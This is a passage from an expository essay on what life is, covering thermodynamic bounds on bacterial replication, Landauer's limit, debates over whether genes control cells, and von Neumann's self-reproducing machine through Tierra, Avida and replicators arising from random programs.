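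Nobody can measure how often a bacterium turns back into the nutrient broth it grew from. England therefore used an event he took to be likelier, in which all the peptide bonds that hold the cell's proteins together break spontaneously in water. *E. coli* has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts about 600 years if left alone. For a division time of 20 minutes, he estimated the heat required by irreversibility at 42kT per bond. Arranging the raw materials into a cell adds at most about 10kT per bond. The measured heat is 220kT per bond, or about 1.5 billionths of a joule per division.

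On England's figures, *E. coli* produces a little over five times the minimum heat of 42kT per bond, and most of that minimum comes from making copies that do not easily fall apart rather than from putting their parts in order. MIT News reported that the bacterium's replication was "nearly as efficient as possible", but the paper is more cautious. Under the bound alone, *E. coli* might grow dramatically faster while producing the same heat, though England expects the speed of its slowest reactions to limit growth much more tightly. England's 2012 preprint of the same title gave a minimum of 75kT per bond, which put the bacterium's heat at less than three times the minimum, so the margin depends heavily on how one models the reversal of replication, which never happens in practice.

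Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, objects to inferring rates of growth and decay from P₁ and P₂. The reverse of copying needs two replicators, one to break down and one to catalyse the breakdown, so in the simplest case its rate rises with the square of the population, while the rate of ordinary death rises only in proportion to the population. If most replicators instead reverted to their ingredients unaided, thermodynamics would require most new ones to form unaided too, so they would not be replicators.

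Real replicators avoid this by decaying into something else, as a dead bacterium does not turn back into broth and oxygen. But growth and death are then separate processes, and no general law ties their rates to the heat of replication. Kolchinsky calculates that if we use the formula anyway, with the observed *E. coli* death rate of about 5 in 10,000 per generation, it gives a minimum of only 7.6kT per division. That is less than a cell gets from splitting one molecule of ATP, its usual energy carrier. The bacterium actually produces about 3.3 × 10¹¹ units of entropy.

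Kolchinsky's argument seems to rule out reading England's result as a law of growth and death. It does not affect the general inequality, which Kolchinsky himself uses and *Biology and Nonequilibrium* (2015) rederives from deterministic laws of motion. The estimate for a bacterium holds if complete reversal is less likely than the breaking of every bond. That is plausible, but Kolchinsky reasonably warns against trusting intuition about events this improbable.

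Even on the most favourable reading, England's inequality does not provide a test for life. England says it also applies to computers and molecular motors. It sets a minimum on the heat produced by replication once a replicator exists, but does not imply that matter with energy flowing through it will tend to start replicating. Applying it also requires someone to decide what counts as a copy, since the atoms of a bacterium and of the sugar it eats follow the same laws.

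### Landauer's limit

Computers also have a minimum energy use set by thermodynamics. The reasoning goes back to 1867, when the Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watches the molecules in a box of gas and opens and closes a shutter so that fast ones collect on one side and slow ones on the other. The being seems to use no energy, yet the resulting temperature difference could drive an engine. Davies (2020), in *Does new physics lurk inside living matter?*, explains that the being must use energy at some later stage, for example when it clears its memory to start again.

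In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer stated the minimum heat released by erasing a memory. A one-bit memory may hold 0 or 1 before erasure but always holds 0 afterwards, so its entropy falls by k ln 2. The second law requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat, which is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 20 °C. England's inequality gives the same minimum, because Δs is −ln 2 for an erased bit and the right-hand side cannot be negative if the reset always works.

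Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested the limit in 2012. They used a laser to hold a glass bead, about two thousandths of a millimetre across, in water in one of two neighbouring traps, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the traps and tilted the system until the bead ended up in the chosen trap. Fast erasures released more heat than the limit, but as they slowed the procedure, the average heat fell towards the limit, kT ln 2, and levelled off there. Davies describes a refrigerator that does the reverse, using information about the state of a single electron to draw heat from its surroundings, with an average efficiency of about 75%.

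Erasing information therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, but that minimum doesn't depend on what the information is about. It is the same for a random digit as for a digit of a genome. Efficiency doesn't distinguish living things either. Davies says that the molecular machines that copy DNA work very close to the thermodynamic ideal, but so did Bérut's bead, which nobody would call alive. Computer hardware uses far more energy than the minimum. A processor that draws 700 watts and does 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second uses 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each, about 250 million times the minimum for one bit, although each operation erases many bits.

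### What passes the test

Suppose we call a thing alive if it stays away from equilibrium by taking in free energy and exporting entropy. The table applies this test to five cases. We assume that the heat ends up in surroundings at 293 kelvin, the candle burns a tenth of a gram of wax a minute and the data centre draws 100 megawatts.

| System | Heat given off | Entropy passed on per second | If the supply stops |
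|---|---|---|---|
| Resting adult | 100 W | 0.34 J/K | Dies, within minutes if the oxygen stops |
| Candle flame | about 75 W | about 0.26 J/K | Goes out at once |
| Data centre | 100 MW | about 340,000 J/K | Computing stops, but the chips stay intact |
| Dried bacterial spore | next to none | next to none | Little changes, sometimes for years |
| Stored file of weights | none | none | Nothing changes |

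A flame easily passes the thermodynamic test for life, and in this respect it is not very different from a person. Its entropy stays steady because it sends out as much entropy as it produces.

A data centre also passes the test. Most of its order, in the chips and wiring, survives without power, but computation needs power. A computer's main working memory stores bits as electric charges that leak away within a fraction of a second, so circuits keep rewriting them. In that sense the data centre uses free energy to hold off decay, as does a refrigerator that keeps milk cold. Hintze is right that language models are close to organisms on the thermodynamic definition, but refrigerators are too.

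It is also unclear which part of an AI system would be the living thing. The weights pass the thermodynamic test only while a computer is using them. A running agent may share its processors with unrelated jobs, or move from one machine to another between steps. We can calculate an entropy balance for any boundary, whether around a chip, a building or a city, so we can't use it to decide which of them is an individual.

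The spore fails for the opposite reason. It is far from equilibrium, but energy barriers keep it there by slowing its decay, much as they do for the gene in Schrödinger's formula. Frozen human embryos are a clearer case. Clinics keep them for years in liquid nitrogen at 77 kelvin, where metabolism has stopped, and some have then grown into healthy children. Most biologists would call spores and frozen embryos dormant, and saying they are not alive until they revive, just to save the test, looks arbitrary.

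Drawing on free energy is therefore not sufficient for life. It seems to be necessary over a whole life cycle, but not at every moment. The spore came from a cell that fed, and it must feed to repair its accumulated damage and grow. This weaker requirement still rules out a salt crystal. It doesn't rule out an AI system, but the power a data centre consumes is no evidence that anything inside it is alive.

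## The dispute over what controls a living cell

Hens' eggs and beetles' eggs both have a supply of free energy, so energy cannot explain why one grows into a hen and the other into a beetle. Schrödinger attributed the difference to their chromosomes. He called them "law-code and executive power", meaning that they specify an organism and also bring about its development. Biologists and philosophers still dispute both claims.

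### From the code-script to the genetic program

The claim took its modern form in 1961, through work by François Jacob and Jacques Monod at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. They studied the bacterium *E. coli*, which makes the enzymes for digesting the sugar lactose only when lactose is present. As biologists now understand it, a protein called the lac repressor sits on the DNA beside the genes for these enzymes and stops the cell from copying the genes into RNA, the first step in making a protein. When lactose enters the cell, a molecule made from it binds to the repressor, which then detaches from the DNA.

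The cell makes the repressor from a gene too. Jacob and Monod concluded that the genome contains plans for proteins and also "a co-ordinated program of protein synthesis and the means of controlling its execution". The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr also proposed a genetic program that year.

Nicholson finds the same three claims in Schrödinger's code-script and in the genetic program:

- Genes fully specify the outcome of development.
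- Someone who knew enough about the genes could compute the embryo.
- Genes start, direct and control development.

The geneticist Walter Gilbert gave the boldest version of the claim that genes specify the outcome. He predicted that people would one day pull a compact disc of their DNA sequence from a pocket and say, "Here is a human being; it's me!" The sequence would just about fit on the disc, since three billion bases at two bits each come to 750 megabytes.

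Nicholson rejects all three claims, but they need separate tests, because a recipe can specify a cake without baking it.

### Brenner's objection

A cell makes a protein in two stages. An enzyme called RNA polymerase copies a gene into RNA. A ribosome, a large assembly of RNA and protein, then reads the RNA three units at a time and joins the matching amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The genome includes genes for RNA polymerase and for the parts of the ribosome, but a cell can use those genes only if it already has RNA polymerase and ribosomes. It inherits its first ones from the cell that divided to produce it.

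In *Schrödinger wrong, von Neumann right*, part of a 1994 interview, the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner said Schrödinger's fundamental error was to think that chromosomes contain the means to carry out the program. Brenner said "they only contain a description of the means to execute it". He credited the mathematician John von Neumann with separating the description from the machinery that reads it before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

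Chromosomes contain proteins as well as DNA, and some of those proteins help regulate genes, so Schrödinger's phrase fits a whole chromosome slightly better than it fits bare DNA. But a chromosome still can't make a protein without ribosomes.

Brenner's objection is narrower than Nicholson's. Elsewhere in the Web of Stories interview, Brenner still held that chromosomes contain the information to specify the organism's future organisation. If he is right, genes might specify an organism completely, even though they do not build it by themselves.

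### Copying errors and repair

Schrödinger thought genes last because strong bonds hold them together. DNA's bonds are strong, but heat and water still break some of them. The biochemist Tomas Lindahl estimated that a human cell loses up to 10,000 bases a day from the backbone of its DNA. The cell has six billion base pairs, so at that rate a gene of 1,000 base pairs would lose a base about every 20 months on average. Without repair, the gene for the Habsburg lip would not have lasted one lifetime, let alone four centuries.

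Copying DNA also introduces errors. If DNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA, adds the wrong base, the end of the new strand fits badly and the enzyme stalls. This gives a second part of the enzyme time to cut off the wrong base, a step called proofreading. Other proteins then bind to any remaining mismatched pairs. They remove a stretch of the new strand around each one, and a polymerase fills the gap.

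Nicholson puts the error rate in DNA copying at about 1 in 10,000 bases before correction and about 1 in a billion afterwards. In a genome of three billion base pairs, correction therefore reduces the errors per copy from about 300,000 to three. Noble and Bourret (2026), in *The principles of systems biology*, put the final rate at about 1 in 10 billion. A common textbook figure after proofreading but before mismatch repair is 1 in 10 million, or 300 errors per copy.

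Nicholson concludes from this that the cell makes its genes stable, rather than the genes making the cell stable. That solves Schrödinger's puzzle, but it leaves out that repair also depends on genes, so the genes and the rest of the cell preserve each other. Proteins can replace a lost base correctly only because the opposite strand determines which base belongs there, and the cell makes those proteins from genes. Bacteria with a defective gene for mismatch repair mutate roughly a hundred times as often as normal ones.

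Noble and Bourret go further and infer that the cell as a whole must act on its DNA from above. They cite experiments in which DNA and RNA copied themselves without a cell and made an error every few thousand base pairs, a rate that would mean nearly a million errors in a human genome. Cells do delay division when their DNA is damaged, which gives the inference some support. But most correction happens when one molecule acts on another beside it. The error rates show that DNA needs enzymes to be copied accurately, which few defenders of the genetic program would deny.

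### Noise in gene expression

Even with an accurate copy of a gene, a cell does not use it exactly the same way each time. In *Stochastic Gene Expression in a Single Cell* (2002), Elowitz, Levine and colleagues asked how much of the variation between genetically identical cells comes from chance in the use of the gene itself. Cells might also differ because some have more polymerases or repressor than others. Measuring one protein across many cells can't separate these causes.

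They therefore put two genes into the chromosome of *E. coli*, one for a protein that glows cyan and one for a protein that glows yellow. The two genes had identical control sequences. The genes also sat at equal distances from the point where the cell starts copying its chromosome, so that neither would usually have more copies than the other. A cell with more polymerases than its neighbours should be brighter in both colours, so any difference in brightness between the two colours within one cell must come from chance events at each gene.

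Elowitz and colleagues photographed the cells through two filters and measured noise, the standard deviation of brightness divided by its average. They called the differences between colours within a cell intrinsic noise, and the variation that both colours share extrinsic noise. The squares of the two add up to the square of the total. These are four of their results:

| Strain | Relative brightness | Intrinsic noise | Extrinsic noise | Total noise |
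|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lac repressor | 1.00 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Normal lac repressor | 0.03 | 25% | 33% | 41% |
| Normal repressor, disabled by a chemical | 1.00 | 6.3% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| No repressor, *recA* gene deleted | 0.81 | 10.5% | 4.6% | 11.4% |

When the repressor was active, two genes with the same control sequences in the same cell typically differed in output by about a quarter. Neither the DNA sequence nor the general state of the cell can explain the difference, because both genes shared them.

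Elowitz and colleagues also found that the square of the intrinsic noise fitted c₁/m + c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are constants and m is the average brightness, which they took to be proportional to the number of RNA copies. The first term follows Schrödinger's square-root rule, so cutting the number of RNA copies to a quarter doubles that part of the noise. In these bacteria, events governed by a single gene were subject to the statistics of small numbers, though Schrödinger thought such events escaped them.

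At high output, total noise was below 8%, so the experiment doesn't show that gene expression is chaotic. Deleting *recA*, a gene that helps to rescue stalled DNA copying, roughly doubled the intrinsic noise, so genes also affect the amount of noise. Elowitz and colleagues infer that reliable cells may need networks of genes that suppress noise or tolerate it.

### Regular organs from irregular cells

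Embryos are much more predictable than the output of one gene. The biologist Paul Weiss described the contrast in 1973. An experimenter can mark out the regions of an early embryo that will form the heart and the liver, but the paths of individual cells within a region differ from embryo to embryo. Nicholson quotes Weiss's summary, "determinacy in the gross despite demonstrable indeterminacy in the small".

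Large numbers explain part of this. If each of 10,000 cells has an independent 30% chance of becoming muscle, usually between about 2,950 and 3,050 of them will. But those cells would be scattered at random. To form a heart in the right place, cells must respond to one another and to their position.

Some animals don't fit Weiss's description. In the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, biologists have traced the lineages of all 671 embryonic cells, and these lineages hardly vary from one worm to the next. Nicholson calls the worm an exception and says most developing animals are less predictable.

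An essay in Chemistry World cites this tolerance of small variations as an argument against Schrödinger's comparison with clockwork. A watch will almost certainly stop if someone removes a cog, while a cell does not need each protein in an exact place. Noble and Bourret report that Hillenmeyer and colleagues found in 2008 that disabling any one of about 80% of yeast's 6,000 genes made no difference to well-fed cells. Most of those genes did matter when key nutrients were missing. Such results make it hard to judge a gene's importance by the effect of removing it, and they make clockwork a poor model of a cell.

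Noise makes it impossible to predict each cell's behaviour from the genes alone, though the mind Schrödinger imagined might still predict it if that mind also knew the position of every molecule outside the chromosomes. The developmental biologist Lewis Wolpert asked, more reasonably, whether one could predict the embryo from the DNA and the location of every protein and RNA in the egg. Perhaps one could predict its organs that way, but in most species probably not the fate of every cell.

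### What a cell inherits besides DNA

Wolpert's version includes the contents of the egg, so it no longer claims that DNA alone specifies the outcome. In the fruit fly, those contents help to lay out the embryo's stripes. Conditions outside the egg can matter too. In many turtles, nest temperature determines whether an egg produces a male or a female. A defender of the genetic program can fairly reply that the turtle's genes specify how it responds to temperature, but then the claim is only that genes specify the organism given everything else.

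A stronger objection is that cells inherit some structures directly. Nicholson argues that membranes and many of the compartments inside cells act as templates for their own growth. A cell adds new molecules to an existing membrane rather than building one from nothing. Noble and Bourret correctly add that no gene codes for the fatty molecules in membranes. But genes do code for the enzymes that make those molecules, so the better point is that DNA doesn't specify how a cell arranges them.

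The clearest case comes from *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond creature covered in rows of tiny beating hairs. In 1965 Janine Beisson and Tracy Sonneborn described cells in which a patch of the surface had been turned round, so that some of the rows faced the wrong way. The cells' descendants inherited the reversed rows for hundreds of generations with no change in their genes, because new hairs form next to old ones and take their orientation from them.

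Noble and Bourret also cite a 2005 experiment in which Sun and colleagues put the nucleus of a carp cell into a goldfish egg without its own nucleus. The fish that developed had fewer vertebrae than a carp, so the egg influenced the body plan. This is weaker evidence of inheritance outside DNA than the *Paramecium* result, because the egg contained RNA and proteins made from the mother goldfish's genes, and nobody has shown that the fish's descendants would also have fewer vertebrae.

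These cases refute the claim that DNA alone specifies an organism, but they don't show that membranes and other inherited structures account for many of the differences between species.

### The case for DNA

Everyone in this dispute accepts that a gene needs the rest of the cell. The best argument for treating DNA as special is that it makes a much more specific difference than most other causes. The philosopher James Woodward illustrates this kind of specificity with a radio, whose power switch determines whether it plays and whose tuning dial determines which of many stations it plays. Kenneth Waters, another philosopher, argued in 2007 that DNA in bacteria works like the dial because it determines the sequence of an RNA molecule, while RNA polymerase is closer to the switch.

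Paul Griffiths and colleagues have proposed measuring such specificity in bits. A stretch of 300 bases, for example, has 4³⁰⁰ possible sequences. If all were equally likely, the choice of sequence would supply 600 bits, while the presence or absence of polymerase would supply at most one.

In animals and plants, the contrast is weaker. Their cells often cut the RNA copy of a gene and join the pieces in different ways, so that one gene yields several proteins. The pieces from the fruit-fly gene *Dscam1* can be combined in 38,016 ways, and specifying one takes about 15 bits of information. Factors other than DNA help determine which combination a cell makes, but DNA still determines the sequence of every available piece.

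This is close to what Francis Crick meant by information in 1958, when he defined it as the precise determination of sequence. His "central dogma" was that such information never passes from protein back to DNA or RNA. Noble (2020), in *Evolution in Revolution*, writes that the dogma "is now known to be incorrect", because organisms can alter their own DNA. But Noble and Bourret say that cells do this by selecting among new sequences rather than by reversing the step from DNA to protein. That is compatible with Crick's claim and is evidence only against the broader view that DNA controls everything because it determines protein sequences.

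Genome transplants give the gene-centred side its best experimental evidence. In *Genome transplantation in bacteria*, Lartigue, Glass and colleagues (2007) extracted the whole genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, almost free of protein, and put it into cells of a related species, *M. capricolum*. The donor DNA carried a gene for tetracycline resistance, so they could use the antibiotic to find cells that had taken it up. Only about one cell in 150,000 did, according to Scientific American's *Genome Swap Turns One Microbe into Another*. The descendants of those cells had no detectable DNA from the recipient species and were identical to the donor by several measures. The institute's press release described the new species as ["dictated by the transplanted chromosome"](S12).

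 That release came from JCVI (2007), the J. Craig Venter Institute, where the team worked.

In 2010 Craig Venter and colleagues went further by piecing together a *M. mycoides* genome of about a million base pairs from synthetic DNA, as The Scientist's *Most Extensive Synthetic Genome Project to Date* recounts. They too put the genome into living *M. capricolum* cells.

The new genome can't have done this alone, because the recipient's polymerases and ribosomes had to read it first. "Dictated" is therefore too strong for the first few hours. It is close to accurate after 20 divisions, when each descendant has on average about a millionth of the original cell's proteins and its other proteins are encoded by the new genome.

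The recipient cell need not even be able to live on its own. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) killed recipient cells with a drug that cross-linked their DNA. They then installed a synthetic genome, and some of the cells grew and divided again, as Simms (2026) reports in *'Zombie' cells blur the line between living and non-living things*. A genome therefore needs an organised cell with working machinery, whether or not that cell still has usable DNA of its own.

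### Polanyi on boundary conditions

If neither DNA nor any other part of the cell has sole control, we need another account of how the cell is controlled. In his 1968 essay "Life's Irreducible Structure", the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that physical laws only partly determine what happens, and that boundary conditions, the limits within which the laws operate, determine the rest. For example, if we keep adding dye at one end of Schrödinger's tank and removing it at the other, diffusion produces a steady gradient instead of evening out the colour.

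A machine's parts obey the laws of physics and chemistry, but those laws would still hold if somebody smashed it. An engineer has shaped the parts so that the laws produce a useful result. Polanyi thought that organisms also depend on structures that harness physical laws, and he counted DNA among them. The chemistry of DNA's backbone allows the bases to come in any order. If chemical forces fixed the order, as they do in a salt crystal, DNA could carry no message.

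Polanyi is right about the chemistry, and his argument improves on Schrödinger's in one respect, because it explains why a gene needs a sequence that chemistry does not fix, as well as strong bonds. He did not think DNA was enough to build a body. He cited Weiss's work on embryos and suggested that development also needs some integrating principle, which he left vague.

His conclusion that life cannot be reduced to physics and chemistry is less convincing. The laws of physics do not determine the shape of a river valley either, and nobody concludes that rivers are irreducible. To distinguish organisms from rivers, we would have to explain where an organism's boundary conditions come from. Natural selection is an obvious part of the answer, and it requires no principle beyond physics.

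### Pattee on molecules as symbols

In a 1969 paper, the physicist Howard Pattee asked how a molecule becomes a message. He answered that it does so only within a larger set of constraints that reads it consistently.

Protein-making illustrates his point. A small RNA molecule called a transfer RNA has three bases at one end that pair with the gene's RNA copy, and it carries an amino acid at the other end. A separate enzyme recognises each kind of transfer RNA and attaches the amino acid that goes with it. The two ends don't touch, and the three bases don't attract the right amino acid.

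In 1962 François Chapeville and colleagues tested whether the ribosome checks which amino acid a transfer RNA carries. They let an enzyme attach cysteine to its transfer RNA, then chemically changed the cysteine into alanine. The ribosome put alanine where the messenger RNA coded for cysteine. The meaning of the three bases therefore depends on the enzymes that match transfer RNAs with amino acids, much as a word's meaning depends on its users.

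The cell makes those enzymes by reading their genes, and it needs the same enzymes to read those genes. Pattee later called this kind of loop semantic closure. The loop makes Brenner's distinction more precise, because DNA describes its own readers but the description means nothing until they exist.

Pattee's account also explains why a gene needs to specify so little. The gene sets the order of amino acids, and the protein then folds largely through ordinary physical forces, which no gene has to describe. His account does not explain how the loop started. Chapeville's result is a good reason to keep the word "symbol", since changing what the transfer RNA carried changed what the same three bases stood for, though some would object that the word adds nothing to the chemistry.

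### Noble on constraint and chance

Noble puts less weight on symbols and more on the organism as a whole. His principle of "biological relativity" is that no level of a living system, from molecules to organs, is privileged as a cause. Molecules follow the usual laws, but cells, tissues and organs set the boundary conditions within which they do so.

His best example is the heart's natural pacemaker, which he began modelling mathematically in 1960. Proteins called ion channels let charged atoms through a cell's membrane, which changes the voltage across it. The voltage in turn opens and closes the channels, and this cycle produces a regular beat. If a modeller holds the voltage fixed, the rhythm stops even though every channel is still there. The rhythm therefore depends on a voltage that all the channels produce together, rather than on any single protein.

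Noble and Bourret also argue that biological relativity is a mathematical necessity, because nobody can solve the equations for a system's parts without boundary conditions. This proves less than they suggest, since a pan of soup has boundary conditions too, and the need for them does not show that every level matters equally. The pacemaker is better evidence because we can see what the higher level does in that case.

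Noble also argues that organisms use randomness. When an unfamiliar virus invades, certain immune cells change their antibody genes at a very high rate, and the body multiplies the cells whose antibodies bind best. Noble compares this to shuffling a pack of cards and choosing a useful hand. He attributes the changes to cells turning off error correction, but an enzyme damages the antibody genes and faulty repair turns the damage into mutations.

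Noble takes the immune system's mutation of antibody genes as evidence that organisms are purposive and can steer their own evolution. The immune system does restrict where the mutations occur, and selection gives the result a direction. But the mutations are random with respect to which antibody will work, and people do not pass the altered genes to their children. The immune response is variation and selection inside a body. It shows that chance can serve a function, which is a serious problem for Schrödinger's picture of life as clockwork, but not that organisms guide evolution in the way Noble proposes.

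### What "control" means

Much of the remaining dispute depends on what "control" means. One example is how *E. coli* regulates tryptophan, an amino acid it can make. When tryptophan is plentiful, it binds to a repressor, and together they block the genes for the enzymes that make more. Production then falls, and as the tryptophan level drops, the repressor comes off the DNA and production rises again.

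If controlling something means only making a difference to it, then genes control the level of tryptophan in a cell, but so do the repressor, the ribosomes and the food in the dish. In that sense genes undeniably control the cell, but saying so tells us very little. If control means specifying something in detail, DNA is the best candidate for what controls the sequences of the enzymes, but not for what controls how much tryptophan the cell contains at a given moment.

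To an engineer, control means holding a quantity near a target. In that sense the whole loop is the controller, and cutting it at the gene, the repressor or the point where tryptophan binds would end the regulation. Schrödinger's "executive power" suggests a single part that starts the process and carries it out. Experiments leave little doubt that the bacterium has no such part. Someone who says that genes control the cell, and means only that they provide a detailed specification, can accept this.

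There is still little evidence about how far inherited structures outside DNA shape an organism. Seidel and colleagues say that genome transplants have worked only within one branch of a single group of bacteria. Transplants between more distant species may fail because the recipient's machinery cannot read the new genome, or because of technical obstacles such as enzymes that cut up foreign DNA. Disabling the recipient's genome first removes one technical obstacle, since any cell that grows afterwards must be using the new DNA. If the method works between more distantly related species, biologists could test how different a recipient cell can be from the donor and still turn into the donor's kind of cell.

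## Life as copying and evolution, from von Neumann to language models

A transplanted genome can take over a cell only because the cell already has the machinery to read and copy it. In the late 1940s von Neumann worked out how a machine could give its offspring both a description of itself and the machinery to read it. Brenner credited him with separating the two. Von Neumann's design suggests that we could also identify life by whether it makes copies that vary and pass on their variations. Copying and variation don't obviously require molecules, so a computer program might count as alive by this test.

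### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

Factories usually make things simpler than themselves, and von Neumann wanted to know how a machine could make something at least as complex as itself. According to *Fundamental Principles in Bacterial Physiology* (2017), he also wanted a definition of self-replication that excluded trivial cases such as the growth of a crystal.

A machine that builds its offspring from instructions faces a difficulty. The offspring needs instructions too, so the instructions would have to describe themselves, then that description, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution was a tape that describes the machine but not the tape. The machine has three parts:

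- The constructor reads a description and builds whatever it describes out of loose parts.
- The copier duplicates a tape without acting on its contents.
- The controller switches the other two on and off.

The tape describes all three. Reproduction then goes like this:

1. The controller starts the copier, which duplicates the tape.
2. The controller starts the constructor, which reads the original tape and builds a new constructor, copier and controller.
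3. The controller puts the duplicate tape into the new machine and releases it.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. The order doesn't matter. A program in *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) builds first, then rewinds its tape and copies it. But both uses are necessary. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) considers a constructor that builds another constructor without copying the tape. The offspring has no description, so it can't reproduce.

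The design also allows inheritance. A random change to the tape passes to the offspring's body and tape, and to later generations. But if an accident bends one of the machine's arms, the offspring's arm is straight, because the tape still describes a straight one.

*Mechanical Self-replication* (2024) matches the constructor with the ribosome, the tape with DNA or RNA, and the copier with RNA polymerase. DNA polymerase is a better match for the copier, since it makes the copy that a daughter cell inherits. The controller has no obvious counterpart, because no single part of a bacterium regulates the whole cell.

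Von Neumann died in 1957 before finishing a detailed version, which was to run on a grid of cells, each with 29 possible states. Arthur Burks completed his manuscript and published it in 1966.

### Testing the Darwinian definition

Natural selection requires reproduction, variation that offspring inherit, and differences in how many offspring the variants leave. The Darwinian definition of life that NASA uses requires a system to be capable of evolving this way, and to be "self-sustaining" and "chemical". Mules are a hard case for the evolution requirement, viruses for "self-sustaining", and computer programs for "chemical".

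The mule is a problem for the definition "capable of Darwinian evolution" because only populations evolve, an objection that the astrobiologist Sara Walker also makes in *AI Is Life*. A defender could reply that an individual is alive if it belongs to an evolving population, but mules don't breed, so they don't form one. Adding the offspring of evolving populations would include mules, but it would also include dead mules. The definition seems to describe life as a process that runs over generations, and it leaves open which individuals are alive.

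Viruses evolve quickly, so whether they count as alive under the definition depends on what "self-sustaining" means. Hintze argues that no organism is self-sustaining in the strict sense. Humans need a mate to reproduce, and food that contains the amino acids their bodies can't make. That is true, but a human cell builds its own ribosomes, while a virus relies on its host's. To exclude viruses, the definition would have to allow a living thing to take in materials but not to use another organism's cellular machinery, and it doesn't make that distinction.

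The word "chemical" in NASA's definition of life excludes every computer program. NASA has a practical reason to keep the word, since anything alive on Mars is almost certainly chemical. But using it in a general account of what life is rules out living programs without an argument. Walker asks whether all life must rely on chemical reactions, and Hintze drops the word.

### Tierra and Avida

The biologist Thomas Ray said he wanted to "synthesize rather than simulate life". In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he proposed a definition of life that does not refer to chemistry. He would call a system living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, which produces structures that its designer neither built in nor foresaw.

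Ray objected to earlier simulations in which a master program copied, mutated and selected lists of predefined genes. The lists could not copy themselves, and the programmer had decided in advance what counted as success. In his own system, Tierra, the organisms are programs that copy themselves. He wrote the ancestor, a program of 80 instructions, and put it in a block of memory with room for 60,000. Programs competed for processor time, which he compared to energy, and for memory, which he compared to space. Random errors altered their instructions, and when the memory filled up, the system removed old or defective programs.

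Tierra was a virtual computer, a program that imitates a machine that doesn't exist. Ray feared that organisms written for real computers might evolve into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He also thought ordinary machine code was too brittle to evolve, because almost any change breaks it. His language had only 32 instructions, about as many as there are kinds of amino acid in proteins. They still allow 32⁸⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, programs of 80 instructions, the ancestor's length, much as Schrödinger's aperiodic crystal allows many arrangements of a few kinds of part.

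Each program could write only to its own memory, but others could read and run its code. Parasites evolved that had lost the instructions for copying and ran a neighbour's instead. Losing those instructions made them shorter, so they reproduced faster. Some hosts became immune, and hyper-parasites evolved that took processor time from the parasites, though Ray had designed none of this.

Avida, which Christoph Adami and colleagues introduced in 1994, gives programs extra processor time for doing useful calculations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues reported that 23 of 50 Avida populations evolved a complicated logical operation when simpler operations were also rewarded. None of 50 populations evolved it when it was the only operation rewarded. Selection among these programs could therefore build a complex function from simpler ones, as Darwin proposed for organs like the eye.

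### Replicators from random programs

Tierra and Avida both began with a hand-written replicator. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, asked whether one would arise without a designer. They filled a computer's memory with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. In the very simple programming language they used, only 10 of the 256 possible bytes are instructions, so a random program contains 2.5 instructions on average.

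In each round, or epoch, the computer paired the programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited time and separated the halves. A running program could overwrite any part of the joined string, so it could change itself or the other program, but nothing in the system rewarded copying.

To detect a takeover by replicators, they measured how much a standard compression program could shrink the whole collection, after allowing for some bytes being commoner than others. Random strings hardly shrink, but a collection full of copies shrinks a great deal. They ran each of these versions 1,000 times:

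| Starting programs | Random mutation | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, paired in a fixed sequence | No | 16,000 | about 50% |
| Random | Yes | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The short runs test whether the replicators were present from the start by chance. When a hand-written replicator was added, it took over in 22% of these runs. Without one, takeovers occurred in 0.3%. If replicators present by chance spread equally well, only about 1.4% of the random collections started with one, too few to explain the takeovers in 40% of the long runs. Mutation can't explain them either, since takeovers were at least as common without it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that most replicators arise because programs rewrite themselves and each other, and the controls support this well.

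Whether replicators appear depends heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, an older language, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. None arose even in a variant where 25 bytes were enough. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible strings of 25 bytes, so that replicator would almost never arise by chance. The researchers think the length of the shortest replicator is critical but probably not the only factor.

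Copying was also easier in the 2024 experiment than in von Neumann's machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the rules of his grid are simple and general, and that the replicator has to carry its own constructor. The 2024 language has an instruction that copies a byte, and each program is its own description, so copying the string reproduces the program. The experiment is good evidence that replicators can arise without a designer where copying is easy, but much weaker evidence about how cells could have begun, since in a cell one set of molecules describes another set that reads it.

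Agüera y Arcas and colleagues identify life with the takeover itself. In a book also called *What Is Life?*, Agüera y Arcas goes further and argues that life is computation, because von Neumann showed that a machine must read and carry out instructions to reproduce itself. *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* traces the idea of the constructor to Alan Turing's universal computer. But a payroll program computes without reproducing, so computation isn't sufficient for life. Reproduction also doesn't need a universal machine. In 1984 Christopher Langton described a small loop on a grid that copies itself but can't build anything else. It seems safer to say that the kind of heredity cells have requires some information processing.

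### Alive or only simulated

The philosopher John Searle pointed out, in an argument about computer minds, that a simulated rainstorm doesn't get anyone wet. Pattee made a similar point about artificial life in 1989. He argued that a simulation consists of symbols that represent a thing, while a realisation is a physical object that does that thing's job. On this view, a program that models an organism is not alive, because it only represents one.

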